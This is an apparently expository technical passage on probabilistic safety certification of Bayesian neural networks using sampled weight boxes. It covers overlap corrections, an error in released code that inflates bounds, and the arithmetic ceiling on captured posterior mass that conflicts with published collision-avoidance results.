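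In the example, w₁ falls between −0.6 and 1.4 with probability 0.645, and w₂ falls between −1.3 and 0.7 with probability 0.661. The first box therefore holds 0.645 × 0.661 = 0.426 of the probability. The second holds 0.543 × 0.511 = 0.278.

The product formula fails if the weights are correlated in the posterior. In that case, Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the total probability of the boxes by random sampling. The boxes are still proved safe, but their total probability is an estimate, so the final bound is statistical rather than sound unless another method bounds the integral of the posterior over the boxes.

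Some training methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), represent the posterior as a finite list of weight vectors. In their 2023 follow-up, Wicker and colleagues set λ to 0 for such a list, so that each box shrinks to a single vector and has the probability the list assigns to that vector. If the list has 1,000 equally likely vectors and the verifier proves 900 of them safe, P_safe is at least 0.9 under that list. This guarantee does not extend to the continuous posterior that the list approximates.

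### Boxes that overlap

The two kept boxes in the example have probabilities 0.426 and 0.278, which add up to 0.704. But the boxes overlap where w₁ lies between −0.6 and 0.2 and w₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.7, so the sum counts this region twice. The overlap is also a box, so the same formula gives its probability, 0.091. The captured mass is therefore 0.704 − 0.091 = 0.613, which is a lower bound on the true probability of safety, 0.948.

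With more boxes, the exact correction is the inclusion-exclusion principle. It adds the probabilities of all boxes, subtracts those of all pairwise overlaps, adds back those of all triple overlaps, and so on. For N boxes the formula has 2ᴺ − 1 terms, which is too many to compute for thousands of boxes that all overlap.

Wicker and colleagues propose stopping the formula early. The Bonferroni inequalities guarantee that the result is a lower bound if the last terms included were subtracted, and an upper bound if they were added. The simplest lower bound is

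P(union) ≥ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) − Σᵢ<ⱼ P(Hᵢ ∩ Hⱼ),

where H₁, H₂ and so on are the kept boxes.

This bound is poor when many boxes cover the same region. Suppose every box is the same and holds probability p. One box gives p and two give 2p − p = p, which are both correct. Three boxes give 3p − 3p = 0, and four give 4p − 6p = −2p, so drawing more samples can make the corrected bound worse. A verifier can avoid this by applying the formula to a subset of the boxes, since any subset of safe boxes gives a valid bound.

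Another option is to cut the boxes into pieces that don't overlap. This is awkward because removing one box from another rarely leaves a box. With n weights, describing what remains can take up to 2n smaller boxes. Wicker and colleagues also consider rejecting any new box that overlaps an earlier one, but note that this takes a lot of computation when there are many samples and parameters.

Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap for every weight. For two independent draws from a Gaussian posterior, the chance of this is erf(λ) for one weight and erf(λ)ⁿ for n weights. For the aircraft collision network, which has 7,177 weights and biases, this chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at λ = 2 and about 0.85 at λ = 3. In a large network, the correction for overlap therefore matters a great deal for wide boxes but hardly at all for narrow ones.

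The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes before adding their probabilities. Wicker and colleagues describe this step only as merging them "iteratively over each dimension". Merging the intervals in each dimension separately can produce an unsafe box. In the example, merging the two w₁ intervals gives −1.8 to 1.4, and merging the two w₂ intervals gives −1.3 to 1.9. The verifier never proved the larger box with these sides safe, and it is unsafe because it contains the point (1.4, 1.9), where the output is 2.66.

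### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

A lower bound alone can't distinguish an unsafe network from a weak proof. If the algorithm returns 0.3, P_safe might be 0.31 or 0.99. Wicker and colleagues therefore added an upper bound in 2023. They look for boxes in which every network is unsafe, and subtract the probability of these boxes from 1:

P_safe ≤ 1 − P(union of the unsafe boxes).

A network is unsafe if even one input in T produces an output outside S. The method draws a weight vector and runs a standard adversarial attack on the network it defines, using the network's gradient to search for such an input. It then computes bounds on the outputs that this input can produce across the whole weight box. If every output within those bounds lies outside S, all the networks in the box fail at this input, and the box counts as unsafe.

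Any input in T gives a valid test, so the attack doesn't have to find the worst one, but a better attack proves more boxes unsafe. The limits also tend to be tighter than in the safety test, because the input is a single point and only the weights vary. However, even if every network in a box is unsafe, the method can't use the box unless a single input makes all of them fail.

In the two-weight example, a draw at (2.1, 2.1) with λ = 1 gives a box in which both weights range from 1.1 to 3.1. The lowest output is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so every network in the box is unsafe. The box has probability 0.018, so P_safe is at most 0.982. The two safe boxes give a lower bound of 0.613.

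The upper bound also needs a correction for overlap between boxes, because counting part of the unsafe probability twice would lower the bound, possibly below the true probability of safety.

### Bounds on the averaged prediction

A Bayesian neural network usually predicts by averaging over the posterior. A classifier, for example, averages the probability that each network assigns to each label and picks the label with the highest average. The average can be right even if a sizeable minority of the networks are wrong, so P_safe may be stricter than a user needs. Wicker and colleagues say that a model has "decision robustness" if its averaged decision stays acceptable throughout T.

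To bound the average, the verifier again draws weight boxes, but it doesn't have to sort them into safe and unsafe. For each box Jᵢ it finds the lowest probability mᵢ that any network in the box gives to the correct label at any input in T, and the highest probability Mᵢ. Networks outside the boxes could behave in any way. The lower bound therefore assumes that they give the correct label a probability of 0, and the upper bound assumes that they give it a probability of 1. If the boxes don't overlap, then for every input in T

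Σᵢ P(Jᵢ)·mᵢ ≤ average probability ≤ Σᵢ P(Jᵢ)·Mᵢ + 1 − Σᵢ P(Jᵢ).

Suppose two boxes hold 0.5 and 0.3 of the posterior probability. The probability of the correct label always lies between 0.90 and 0.98 in the first box, and it lies between 0.60 and 0.80 in the second. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.63. The upper bound is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 = 0.93, where the final 0.2 is the posterior probability outside the boxes. Since the lower bound is above 0.5, no other label can have a higher average probability, and the decision is correct for every input in T.

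To find mᵢ, the verifier takes the lower limit on the correct label's score and the upper limit on every other label's score, and converts them into a probability with the softmax function. These scores may be impossible to produce together because they depend on the same weights, so the result is a valid lower limit but can be loose.

The gap between the two bounds is at least the posterior probability outside the boxes. If the boxes contain only 1% of the posterior, the gap is at least 0.99, however precisely the verifier bounds the networks inside them.

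Regression poses a further problem because the network's output often has no natural limits, unlike a probability, which lies between 0 and 1. The formula then has no finite worst value to assign to the uncaptured networks, and a Gaussian posterior always leaves some uncaptured. Strictly, the method gives no finite bound on the average unless the output has known limits.

Upper bounds on the averaged prediction can also prove that a network is uncertain. If the upper bound for every label stays below a chosen confidence threshold, the network can't make a confident prediction anywhere in T. Wicker and colleagues use this test on images that fit none of the training labels, such as pictures of clothing shown to a network trained on handwritten digits.

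### Cost, and why more samples may not close the gap

The time needed to check the boxes grows in proportion to N, because each box requires one pass through the network. With IBP, each pass takes O(K·n·m) operations for K hidden layers and a largest weight matrix of size n by m. For each box it keeps, the verifier must also multiply together one probability per weight. Wicker and colleagues give the total for IBP as O(N·n_w·K·n·m), where n_w is the number of weights. This looks too high. The verifier propagates a box and then computes its probability, so the two operation counts should be added rather than multiplied, which gives O(N·(K·n·m + n_w)).

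Correcting for overlap can change the total computation time, because N boxes form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about 55 million for 10,500 boxes. A program can often rule out an overlap quickly, since two boxes don't overlap if their intervals for any one weight don't meet. If most boxes overlap, though, the correction takes time proportional to N². In the 2023 collision-avoidance tests, Wicker and colleagues needed an average of 0.544 seconds to compute the bounds for a Gaussian posterior and 0.073 seconds for an HMC posterior. They say HMC was faster because its boxes never overlap and need no correction.

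If overlap is accounted for exactly, adding a box never reduces the captured mass. But the bound may not approach the true value, which Wicker and colleagues attribute to errors in bound propagation. Take the network ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x) from the discussion of lost dependency. When x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and both weights are fixed at 1, its output is always 0, but IBP gives limits of −0.2 and 0.2. If only outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 count as safe, every box that contains (1, 1) fails the IBP check, and sampling more boxes will never capture the safe networks closest to that point.

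The fixed width of the boxes can have the same effect even when the bounds are exact. Suppose a network's output is a single standard Gaussian weight, and outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe. P_safe is then 0.383. With λ = 1, every box is 2 wide and can't fit in the safe region, which is 1 wide, so the lower bound stays at 0 for any N. With λ = 0.25, every box centred between −0.25 and 0.25 fits, and the kept boxes fill the safe region as N grows.

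### The 2020 experiments

Wicker and colleagues tested the algorithm on their aircraft collision network, whose inputs describe the position and movement of two aircraft. The network scores nine advisories and issues the one with the highest score. They trained it on roughly 5 million examples, and it reached 91% accuracy on the test data.

They checked four properties. φ₁ requires the network to advise a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute throughout a region where this is the right advice. φ₂ requires the same for a climb. φ₃ and φ₄ require the network never to advise the descent or the climb in a region where these manoeuvres would be wrong.

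| Property | Samples | IBP: published bound | IBP: time | LBP: published bound | LBP: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: advises descent | 10,500 | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
| φ₂: advises climb | 9,000 | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| φ₃: never advises descent | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| φ₄: never advises climb | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

For φ₁ and φ₂, the input region consists of three separate boxes. The researchers bounded P_safe for each box and combined the results with the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure. For example, if P_safe is at least 0.99 for each of the three boxes, the probability that a network fails somewhere in them is at most 0.03, so P_safe for the whole region is at least 0.97.

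The times are consistent with running time growing linearly in N. IBP took about 13 milliseconds per sample for all four properties, whether the run used 2,000 samples or 10,500.

The paper also reports tests on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the lower bound computed with IBP was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images. For two layers of 512 neurons, Wicker and colleagues found that the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 networks drawn from the posterior.

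### The error in the code

None of these probabilities is reliable. Batten and colleagues found in 2024 that the code released with the paper computes the captured mass incorrectly, and that its results are large overestimates. They asked two machine learning experts to check the relevant code without telling them it might contain an error, and both independently found the same error.

The correct calculation multiplies the interval probabilities across the weights to get the probability of each box, and then combines the boxes. The code instead merges the intervals from all the kept boxes for each weight, computes the probability of each merged set, and then multiplies these probabilities across the weights.

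Suppose, for example, that two weights are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the verifier has kept the boxes [0, 0.5]² and [0.5, 1]². Each box holds 0.25 of the probability and they touch only at a corner, so together they hold 0.5. But the intervals for each weight, [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], cover everything from 0 to 1, so the code would multiply 1 by 1 and report a probability of 1. That figure includes the squares [0, 0.5] × [0.5, 1] and [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5], whose interiors the verifier never checked.

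The result can even exceed the true probability. In the Gaussian example, the two safe boxes correctly give a bound of 0.613. Suppose further draws at (2, −1) and (−1, 2) add two more safe boxes. The correct captured mass rises to 0.672. The intervals for each weight now cover everything from −2 to 3, which has a probability of 0.976, so the code would report 0.976² = 0.952. This is not a lower bound, because it exceeds the true P_safe of 0.948.

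The error grows with the number of samples and weights. With thousands of samples, the merged intervals for each weight cover almost its entire distribution, even if each box holds almost no probability. Suppose the verifier has kept 10,500 boxes with λ = 1 for a network with 7,177 independent Gaussian weights. The faulty calculation gives about 0.98, but a single box holds at most 0.683 to the power of 7,177, and all 10,500 together hold less than 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰. The code could therefore report a figure close to the published ones when the boxes hold almost no probability. This example doesn't give the correct values for the collision-avoidance network, because the published table doesn't list the margin.

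The comparison with 500 sampled networks was unlikely to reveal the problem. If most networks are safe, both the sampled estimate and the inflated bound are high, and their agreement looks like evidence that the bound is tight.

Batten and colleagues corrected the code, searched for the best box size, and reran the method with LBP on the MNIST networks. For networks with one hidden layer of 128, 256 and 512 neurons, the average lower bound was 26%, 22% and 10%. For two layers of 256, 512 and 1,024 neurons, it was 72%, 22% and 0%. These runs had a limit on the number of LBP calls per image, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the published ones. Still, an average of 22% for two layers of 512 neurons is hard to reconcile with the close agreement reported in 2020. Batten and colleagues give no corrected figures for the collision-avoidance network.

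The error affects only the last step of the calculation, not the proofs for the individual boxes, the running times or the theorem that the algorithm gives a lower bound. Batten and colleagues state that the method itself is correct. Wicker and colleagues published a revised version of their 2023 paper in 2025. It contains no reply to the finding and links to a different code repository from the 2020 one.

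Some of the 2023 results also look too high. For a photograph of a speed-limit sign, Wicker and colleagues report that the averaged probability of the correct label is at least 0.81 for every small change to the image. Their traffic-sign tests used three boxes with λ = 3 on a Gaussian posterior over about 471,000 network parameters. If all the parameters are random and independent, each box holds at most 0.9973⁴⁷¹⁰⁰⁰ of the posterior mass, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. The lower bound on the averaged probability can't exceed the total mass in the boxes, so the published formula would then give practically 0. This suggests that the 2023 code has a similar error, although the arithmetic alone isn't enough to locate it.

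## How wide must weight boxes be, and how many are needed?

If every network in a weight box is safe, the box proves only that the probability of safety is at least the box's own posterior probability. In a network with thousands of weights, that probability is close to zero for a box of moderate width. To prove a higher probability of safety, the user can make the boxes wider or draw more of them. If the posterior consists of independent Gaussians, simple arithmetic shows how much each option helps. It also shows that a large published study of collision-avoidance networks can't have obtained its results with the settings it reports.

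### The ceiling on captured mass

A Gaussian density is highest at the mean, so a weight interval with margin λ holds the most probability when it is centred there. It then holds

p_λ = erf(λ/√2),

which is 0.683 for λ = 1, 0.954 for λ = 2 and 0.9973 for λ = 3. With n independent weights these probabilities multiply, so no box with margin λ can hold more than

p_λⁿ.

For 1,000 weights and λ = 3, Batten and colleagues calculate that the ceiling is below 0.08. More precisely, it is 0.067. So even if P_safe were 1 and a verifier proved that every network within three standard deviations of the mean is safe, the resulting lower bound on P_safe would be only 0.067.

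Each weight has a 0.27% chance of falling outside its interval. In a draw of 1,000 weights, an average of 2.7 fall outside. The draw lies in the box only if none do, which has a probability of about e^−2.7, or 0.067. More generally, the ceiling is close to exp(−n(1 − p_λ)), where n(1 − p_λ) is the average number of weights outside their intervals.

The ceiling assumes that the weights are independent and share the same margin. If the weights were perfectly correlated, a box with λ = 3 around the mean would hold 0.9973 of the probability regardless of the number of weights. However, most published methods use independent Gaussians.

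### The margin a network needs

For a box around the mean to hold 0.9 of the probability, no more than 0.105 weights can fall outside it on average. With 1,000 weights, each can have at most about a 1 in 9,500 chance of falling outside, which requires a margin of 3.88. The table gives the margins for other sizes. Its last column is for boxes centred on random draws, which need to be wider.

| Weights | Holds 0.5 | Holds 0.9 | Holds 0.99 | Random centre, holds 0.9 on average |
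|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.39 | 3.88 | 4.42 | 5.48 |
| 10,000 | 3.98 | 4.41 | 4.89 | 6.23 |
| 100,000 | 4.50 | 4.88 | 5.33 | 6.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96 | 5.32 | 5.73 | 7.52 |

The required margin grows slowly with the number of weights n, roughly in proportion to √(2 ln n). A network with a thousand times as many weights needs a box less than one and a half times as wide.

But the captured mass changes abruptly with the margin. For 10,000 weights, the ceiling is 2 × 10⁻¹² at λ = 3, 0.0095 at λ = 3.5, 0.53 at λ = 4 and 0.93 at λ = 4.5. A margin of 3 covers nearly all of a single Gaussian but will give a vacuous bound here, whereas 4.5 could give a strong one. Batten and colleagues saw a similar threshold on MNIST networks. They enlarged each box in equal steps until the safety check failed. The lower bound stayed negligible until the eighth step and reached its maximum by the thirteenth.

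The margin is measured in standard deviations, so it determines how much probability a box holds but not its absolute width. Batten and colleagues took six MNIST networks with posterior standard deviations of about 0.00001 from the 2020 study, and trained two more with standard deviations of about 0.001. With λ = 5, each weight can move by 0.00005 in the first group and 0.005 in the second. For the same number of weights, the two boxes hold the same probability, but the second is a hundred times as wide and much harder to prove safe.

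This affects how to read Wicker and colleagues' claim, in the abstract of their 2020 paper, that their approach can certify networks with millions of parameters. With a million weights and a margin of λ = 3, no box can hold more than about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴ of the probability. Even a box around the mean needs a λ of about 5 to give a useful bound. That may be possible if training has left the posterior very narrow, but such a network is close to an ordinary one with fixed weights.

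### Boxes centred on random draws

The sampling algorithm centres its boxes on random draws from the posterior. These boxes hold much less probability than a box around the mean.

Take a single weight and measure it in standard deviations from its mean. Let c be the randomly drawn centre of the interval and w a second, independent draw. The interval contains w if w − c lies between −λ and λ. The difference between two independent standard normals is a normal with variance 2, so the average probability in the interval is

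Prob(|w − c| ≤ λ) = erf(λ/2).

For λ = 3 this is 0.966, compared with 0.9973 for an interval around the mean, so the chance of falling outside rises from 0.27% to 3.4%. Over 1,000 weights, the average box holds a probability of 0.966¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, which is about 60 trillion times less than the box around the mean.

A few boxes centred near the mean raise this average, so a typical box holds even less, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

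The difference w − c has a standard deviation of √2, so a randomly centred box needs a margin √2 times as large to hold the same probability on average. With 1,000 weights, the margin needed to hold a probability of 0.9 rises from 3.88 to 5.48.

The next table is for a network with 1,000 weights and assumes that every box passes the safety check. The last column gives a minimum, because it mostly ignores the overlap between boxes.

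| Margin λ | Box around the mean | Average random box | Random boxes needed to capture 0.9 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | at least 2 × 10⁷⁴ |
| 3 | 0.067 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | at least 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.009 | at least 98 |
| 5 | 0.9994 | 0.67 | 3 |

At one millisecond per box, checking the boxes needed for λ = 3 would take about 27,000 years, while three boxes are enough for λ = 5.

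### What extra samples can repair

More samples help when each box holds a substantial share of the probability. With 1,000 weights and λ = 5, one random box captures 0.67 of the probability on average, two capture 0.88 and three capture 0.96, after allowing for overlap. With λ = 3, a second box doubles the captured mass from about 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the bound remains vacuous. N boxes hold at most N times as much probability as the most probable one, so a few thousand samples can't make up for a shortfall of fifteen orders of magnitude.

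Samples also help to find safe weights, because a box around a sample may pass the check when the box around the mean fails. But the box around the mean holds more probability than any other box with the same margin, so it is worth trying first. Doing so adds one check.

When the posterior is a finite list of weight vectors, as it is with HMC, each box is a single vector, so the number of checks depends on the length of the list and not on the number of weights. In the revised version of their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues found that HMC needed many more samples than a Gaussian posterior, because each sample adds only a small, fixed share of the probability. For the Gaussian, a single box with a suitable margin could give a useful bound.

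For Gaussian posteriors, Batten and colleagues conclude that as the number of weights grows, large boxes become more important and drawing many boxes becomes less effective. The result therefore depends heavily on the method used to bound the outputs, because thousands of smaller boxes can't make up for bounds that are too loose to prove a single large box safe.

### Quadratic or exponential growth

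Published estimates differ on how fast the sample count N must grow with network size. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues stated, without a derivation, that N must grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons for a given approximation error. A year later, Batten and colleagues wrote that exponentially many boxes would be needed.

The ceiling settles this for a fixed margin. N boxes hold at most N·p_λⁿ, so capturing a mass of m requires

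N ≥ m / p_λⁿ.

The right-hand side grows exponentially with the number of weights. This is true wherever the boxes are placed, and random centres make the growth faster. (Batten and colleagues call the exponent the number of nodes when they introduce the formula, but their numerical example uses the number of parameters, which is correct.)

The difference is large even for small networks. A network with 4 inputs, 5 outputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons each has 3,055 weights and biases. With 100 neurons in each hidden layer, it has 11,105. For λ = 3 and a captured mass of 0.9, the smaller network needs at least 3,500 boxes. The formula gives at least 10¹³ for the larger network, whereas quadratic growth in layer width would give about 14,000.

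The quadratic claim may come from counting weights. If two neighbouring layers each have h neurons, there are h² weights between them, so the number of dimensions grows quadratically with the number of neurons. But the number of dimensions is the exponent in the formula for N, so the logarithm of N grows quadratically, not N itself.

Quadratic growth would be possible if the margin increased with the network. For example, 1/p_λⁿ equals the number of weights if λ is 2.70 for 1,000 weights and 4.35 for a million. But if the user can widen the boxes further, to λ = 5.32, a single box around the mean of a million-weight network captures 0.9 of the probability mass, so a large N is no longer needed to capture it. The difficulty is then proving that such a wide box is safe.

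The conclusion of the 2023 paper repeats the claim of quadratic scaling, applying it to both the computation and the tightness of the bounds. The revised version's conclusion omits this claim and mentions only the underlying problem, that the method has to divide up the weight space.

### The 2023 collision-avoidance study

The ceiling matters most for the largest experiment in the 2023 paper, in which Wicker and colleagues examined a system that gives turning advice to an aircraft when another approaches. The system in their 2020 study advised pilots to climb or descend. The 2023 system has five possible outputs: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. It consists of 40 Bayesian networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 neurons and trained on its own part of the data. The posterior is a set of independent Gaussians.

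The researchers divided the whole input space into about 1.8 million regions. For each region they computed a lower and an upper bound on P_safe using LBP, five samples and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. They called a region certified safe if P_safe was provably above 0.98 and certified unsafe if provably below 0.05. The run took 61 hours on parallel hardware.

They report that 74% of the regions were certified safe and about 21% certified unsafe, which left about 6% undecided. The certified-safe share was lowest for the two strong turns, at 53% for strong left and 55% for strong right. Since the system's accuracy was 92%, Wicker and colleagues concluded that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. They suggest that regulators could use a table of this kind to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. (The outcomes in the table add up to 1,823,302 regions, about 11,000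 more than the printed total. Nearly all of the difference is in the row for strong left, and it barely affects the percentages.)

The paper's introduction puts these networks at about 5,000 parameters, but the architecture implies only 1,255. The paper lists region widths for four inputs, so the first layer has 4 × 125 weights and 125 biases, and the output layer has 125 × 5 weights and 5 biases.

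With λ = 2.5, each weight has a 1.24% chance of falling outside its interval even if the box is centred on the mean, so about 16 of the 1,255 weights fall outside in an average draw. One box can hold at most 0.98758 to the power of 1,255, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, of the probability, and five boxes can hold at most 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. The algorithm centres its boxes on random draws, which lowers the expected total to about 10⁻⁴³.

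With these settings, a sound lower bound on P_safe can't exceed 0.0000008. The upper bound can't fall below 0.9999992, because it equals 1 minus the probability in the unsafe boxes. The method should therefore have left all 1.8 million regions undecided. A single box with a margin of 2.5 can hold more than 0.98 of the probability only if the network has one weight.

The study's bounds on the averaged prediction have the same problem. For the Gaussian posterior, Wicker and colleagues report a gap between the lower and upper bounds that averages 0.08 and reaches about 0.16. But the gap can't be smaller than the probability outside the boxes, which is more than 0.999999.

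Two other experiments in the paper used similar settings. One predicted concrete strength from 8 ingredients and other factors, using 100 hidden neurons. The other classified MNIST digits with 128 hidden neurons.

| Experiment | Weights and biases | Boxes | Margin | Most the boxes can hold | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 1,255 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | P_safe above 0.98 in 74% of regions |
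| Concrete strength | 1,001 | 10 | 2 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | P_safe above 0.7 for input changes up to about 0.03 |
| MNIST digits | 101,770 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵² | Lower bound on the correct label's average probability above 0.5, on average, for changes up to 0.075 |

### Possible explanations

A different parameter count wouldn't resolve the conflict. If the networks had 5,000 parameters, the maximum probability of one box would fall to about 10⁻²⁷. Five boxes with this margin could reach a total of 0.98 only if the network had at most 130 weights, and even then all five would have to be centered on the mean without overlapping, which is impossible.

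Correcting for overlapping boxes doesn't resolve it either. The appendix to the 2023 paper does this with the Bonferroni inequalities, which can only lower the total when applied correctly. The appendix also says that a union of boxes is itself a box, which is generally false, though it is true of an intersection, and its printed formula has the signs reversed.

Suppose a program followed that wording and replaced the five boxes with the smallest box that contains them all, so that each weight's interval ran from the lowest end to the highest. The error that Batten and colleagues found in the 2020 code, which merges each weight's intervals before multiplying, has practically the same effect here. With λ = 2.5 and 1,255 weights, the result would average about 0.09, which is far too high to be a valid bound but also far below 0.98. For the traffic-sign network in the same paper, the same mistake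 would give around 10⁻³⁵⁰ if all 471,000 parameters are random. A repeat of the 2020 error therefore doesn't explain either result. Batten and colleagues examined only the 2020 code.

The table may also describe the HMC posterior, for which the ceiling doesn't apply. If the program treated five sampled vectors as the entire posterior and all five were safe, the bound would be 1. But the paper uses the Gaussian time per region to calculate the table's total computing time, about 11 days on one processor. At the HMC speed, the total would have been about a day and a half.

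The margin may be misreported. The printed algorithm scales it by the variance of each weight, which would make the boxes narrower and the conflict worse, because the prior variance was 0.5 and training normally reduces it. Elsewhere the paper defines a box as w ± γ, which, taken literally, would let every weight move by up to 2.5 regardless of its variance. Such a box could hold enough probability, but its networks would differ so much that LBP could hardly prove them all safe.

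Boxes twice as wide as reported would be consistent with the published figures. With λ = 5, five random boxes in a network of 1,255 weights capture about 0.985 of the probability on average if they all pass the check. Nothing in the paper indicates that the researchers used boxes this wide, and it isn't clear that they would pass.

The revised version doesn't resolve this question. Its experiments section replaces the 1.8 million regions with averages over 1,000 test inputs, for a network with the same hidden layer of 125 neurons. Wicker and colleagues report there that a single box with a suitable margin can give a lower bound of 0.8 on P_safe. This is compatible with the ceiling if the margin was large enough. For 1,255 weights, a randomly centred box needs a margin of about 5.3 to contain a probability of 0.8 on average.

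The published percentages may still be roughly right, because a narrow posterior could put P_safe close to 0 or 1 in most regions. But the reported settings don't prove them. If all five boxes pass the check in a region, five randomly drawn networks are safe there. Treated as a statistical sample, these five networks support the claim that P_safe is at least 0.55 in that region, with 95% confidence.

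## When does a wide interval make the guarantee vacuous?

In a large network, a weight box wide enough to hold a useful share of the posterior may be too wide for the verifier to prove safe. The lower bound is then practically 0, even if almost every network drawn from the posterior is safe. Computing the output intervals exactly does not always prevent this, because a box is often a poor fit for the set of safe weights.

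### The trade-off for one box

Suppose the verifier checks a single box around the posterior mean, using IBP, and the user gradually raises the margin λ. Let λ* be the largest margin at which the proof succeeds. With n independent Gaussian weights, the lower bound on P_safe is

p_λⁿ if λ ≤ λ*, and 0 if λ > λ*,

where p_λ is the probability that one weight falls within λ standard deviations of its mean. For a network with 1,000 weights and λ* = 4, the bound changes as follows:

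| Margin λ | Lower bound on P_safe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 3 | 0.067 |
| 3.5 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 4.1 | 0 |

The best margin is λ*, at the edge of the drop. With 1,000 weights, widening the box by 56% can raise λ* from 2.83 to 4.42 and the best possible bound from about 0.01 to 0.99, turning an almost useless guarantee into a very strong one.

Most bounds should therefore be close to either 0 or 1. Batten and colleagues found this when they enlarged boxes until the proof failed. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. For a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the share was 68.6%. Some of this split may reflect the true P_safe, which is probably close to 0 or 1 for many MNIST images because that network has a very narrow posterior. An average bound of 50% can therefore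 mean that half of the images have a nearly perfect guarantee and the other half have none.

λ* also varies between images. A single margin for a whole test set will be too wide for some images, which then get a bound of 0, and needlessly narrow for others.

The drop is more gradual with several boxes, because some fail before others. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) bounded the chance that a controlled system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. Raising the margin and the sample count improved their bound at first, but too large a margin made it worse by loosening the output bounds.

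λ* depends on the verifier as well as the network, because a conservative verifier may reject safe boxes, as *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) points out. A tighter verifier would raise λ*, but only up to the point where the box really does contain an unsafe network.

### A linear example with exact bounds

Even a very narrow interval can make the guarantee vacuous. One example is a network whose output is the sum of 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of exactly 1. The weights are independent Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ. An output is unsafe only if it exceeds the mean output by more than some tolerance. Each weight appears only once and the inputs do not vary, so IBP gives the exact output range for any box of weights.

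The output is also Gaussian, with standard deviation √1000·σ, or about 31.6σ. For P_safe to be 0.9, the tolerance must be 1.28 output standard deviations.

A centred box over 1,000 weights can prove that P_safe is at least 0.9 only for a network that practically never fails. With margin λ, the box contains a network whose weights are all λσ above their means. That network's output is 1,000λσ above the mean output, which is 31.6λ output standard deviations. The box needs a margin of 3.88 to hold 0.9 of the probability, so it is safe only if the tolerance is at least 123 output standard deviations. With a tolerance that large, the true chance of an unsafe output is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

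Since low outputs are harmless, the box doesn't need a lower limit on any weight. If each weight can take any value up to λσ above its mean, λ = 3.71 is enough for the box to hold 0.9 of the probability. This lowers the required tolerance from 123 to 117, still about 90 times the 1.28 that the network needs.

If the tolerance is 1.28, the largest safe margin is 0.041. The centred box then holds about 10⁻¹⁴⁹⁰ of the probability, and the box without lower limits holds about 10⁻²⁸⁷. No other safe box can hold more, because a box is safe only if the upper limits of its intervals, measured in σ above the mean, add up to no more than 40.5, and the probability is highest when those limits are all equal. Drawing more samples can't help, because N safe boxes hold at most N × 10⁻²⁸⁷.

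The gap comes from a factor of √n. When n weights vary independently, their errors partly cancel, so the error in the sum is typically about √n·σ. At the worst corner of the box, all the errors have the same sign and add up to nλσ, or √n·λ times as much. The margin λ must also rise slowly with n for the box to keep its probability, which widens the gap slightly. The next table gives the required tolerances in output standard deviations.

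| Weights | Tolerance for a true P_safe of 0.9 | Centred box holding 0.9 | Box without lower limits holding 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 33 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 123 | 117 |
| 10,000 | 1.28 | 441 | 425 |

The shape of the box is the only problem here. The safe set contains all weight vectors whose sum is below a threshold, so its boundary is a flat surface slanted relative to every axis. A corner of the box reaches this surface while the box still covers little of the safe set. A verifier that worked with the sum directly would get exactly 0.9.

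The factor is smaller if a few inputs dominate. In general, it is the sum of the inputs' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the factor is 10 instead of 31.6. Images of handwritten digits also have a smaller factor, because most of their pixels are black.

### Looser bounds in deeper networks

In a network with hidden layers, lost dependency and the wrapping effect widen the output interval further. If the input is a single point and the output range grows in proportion to the margin, an interval twice as wide as the exact one halves λ*. Suppose exact intervals would give λ* = 4.5 for a network with 1,000 weights, and so a lower bound of 0.993. Intervals that are 50% too wide reduce λ* to 3 and the bound to 0.067, and intervals twice as wide as the exact ones reduce λ* to 2.25 and the bound to 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

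This problem gets worse in deeper networks. *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes a way to keep a learning agent's weights inside a region already proved safe, and cites the looseness of IBP in deep networks as a limit on the region's size.

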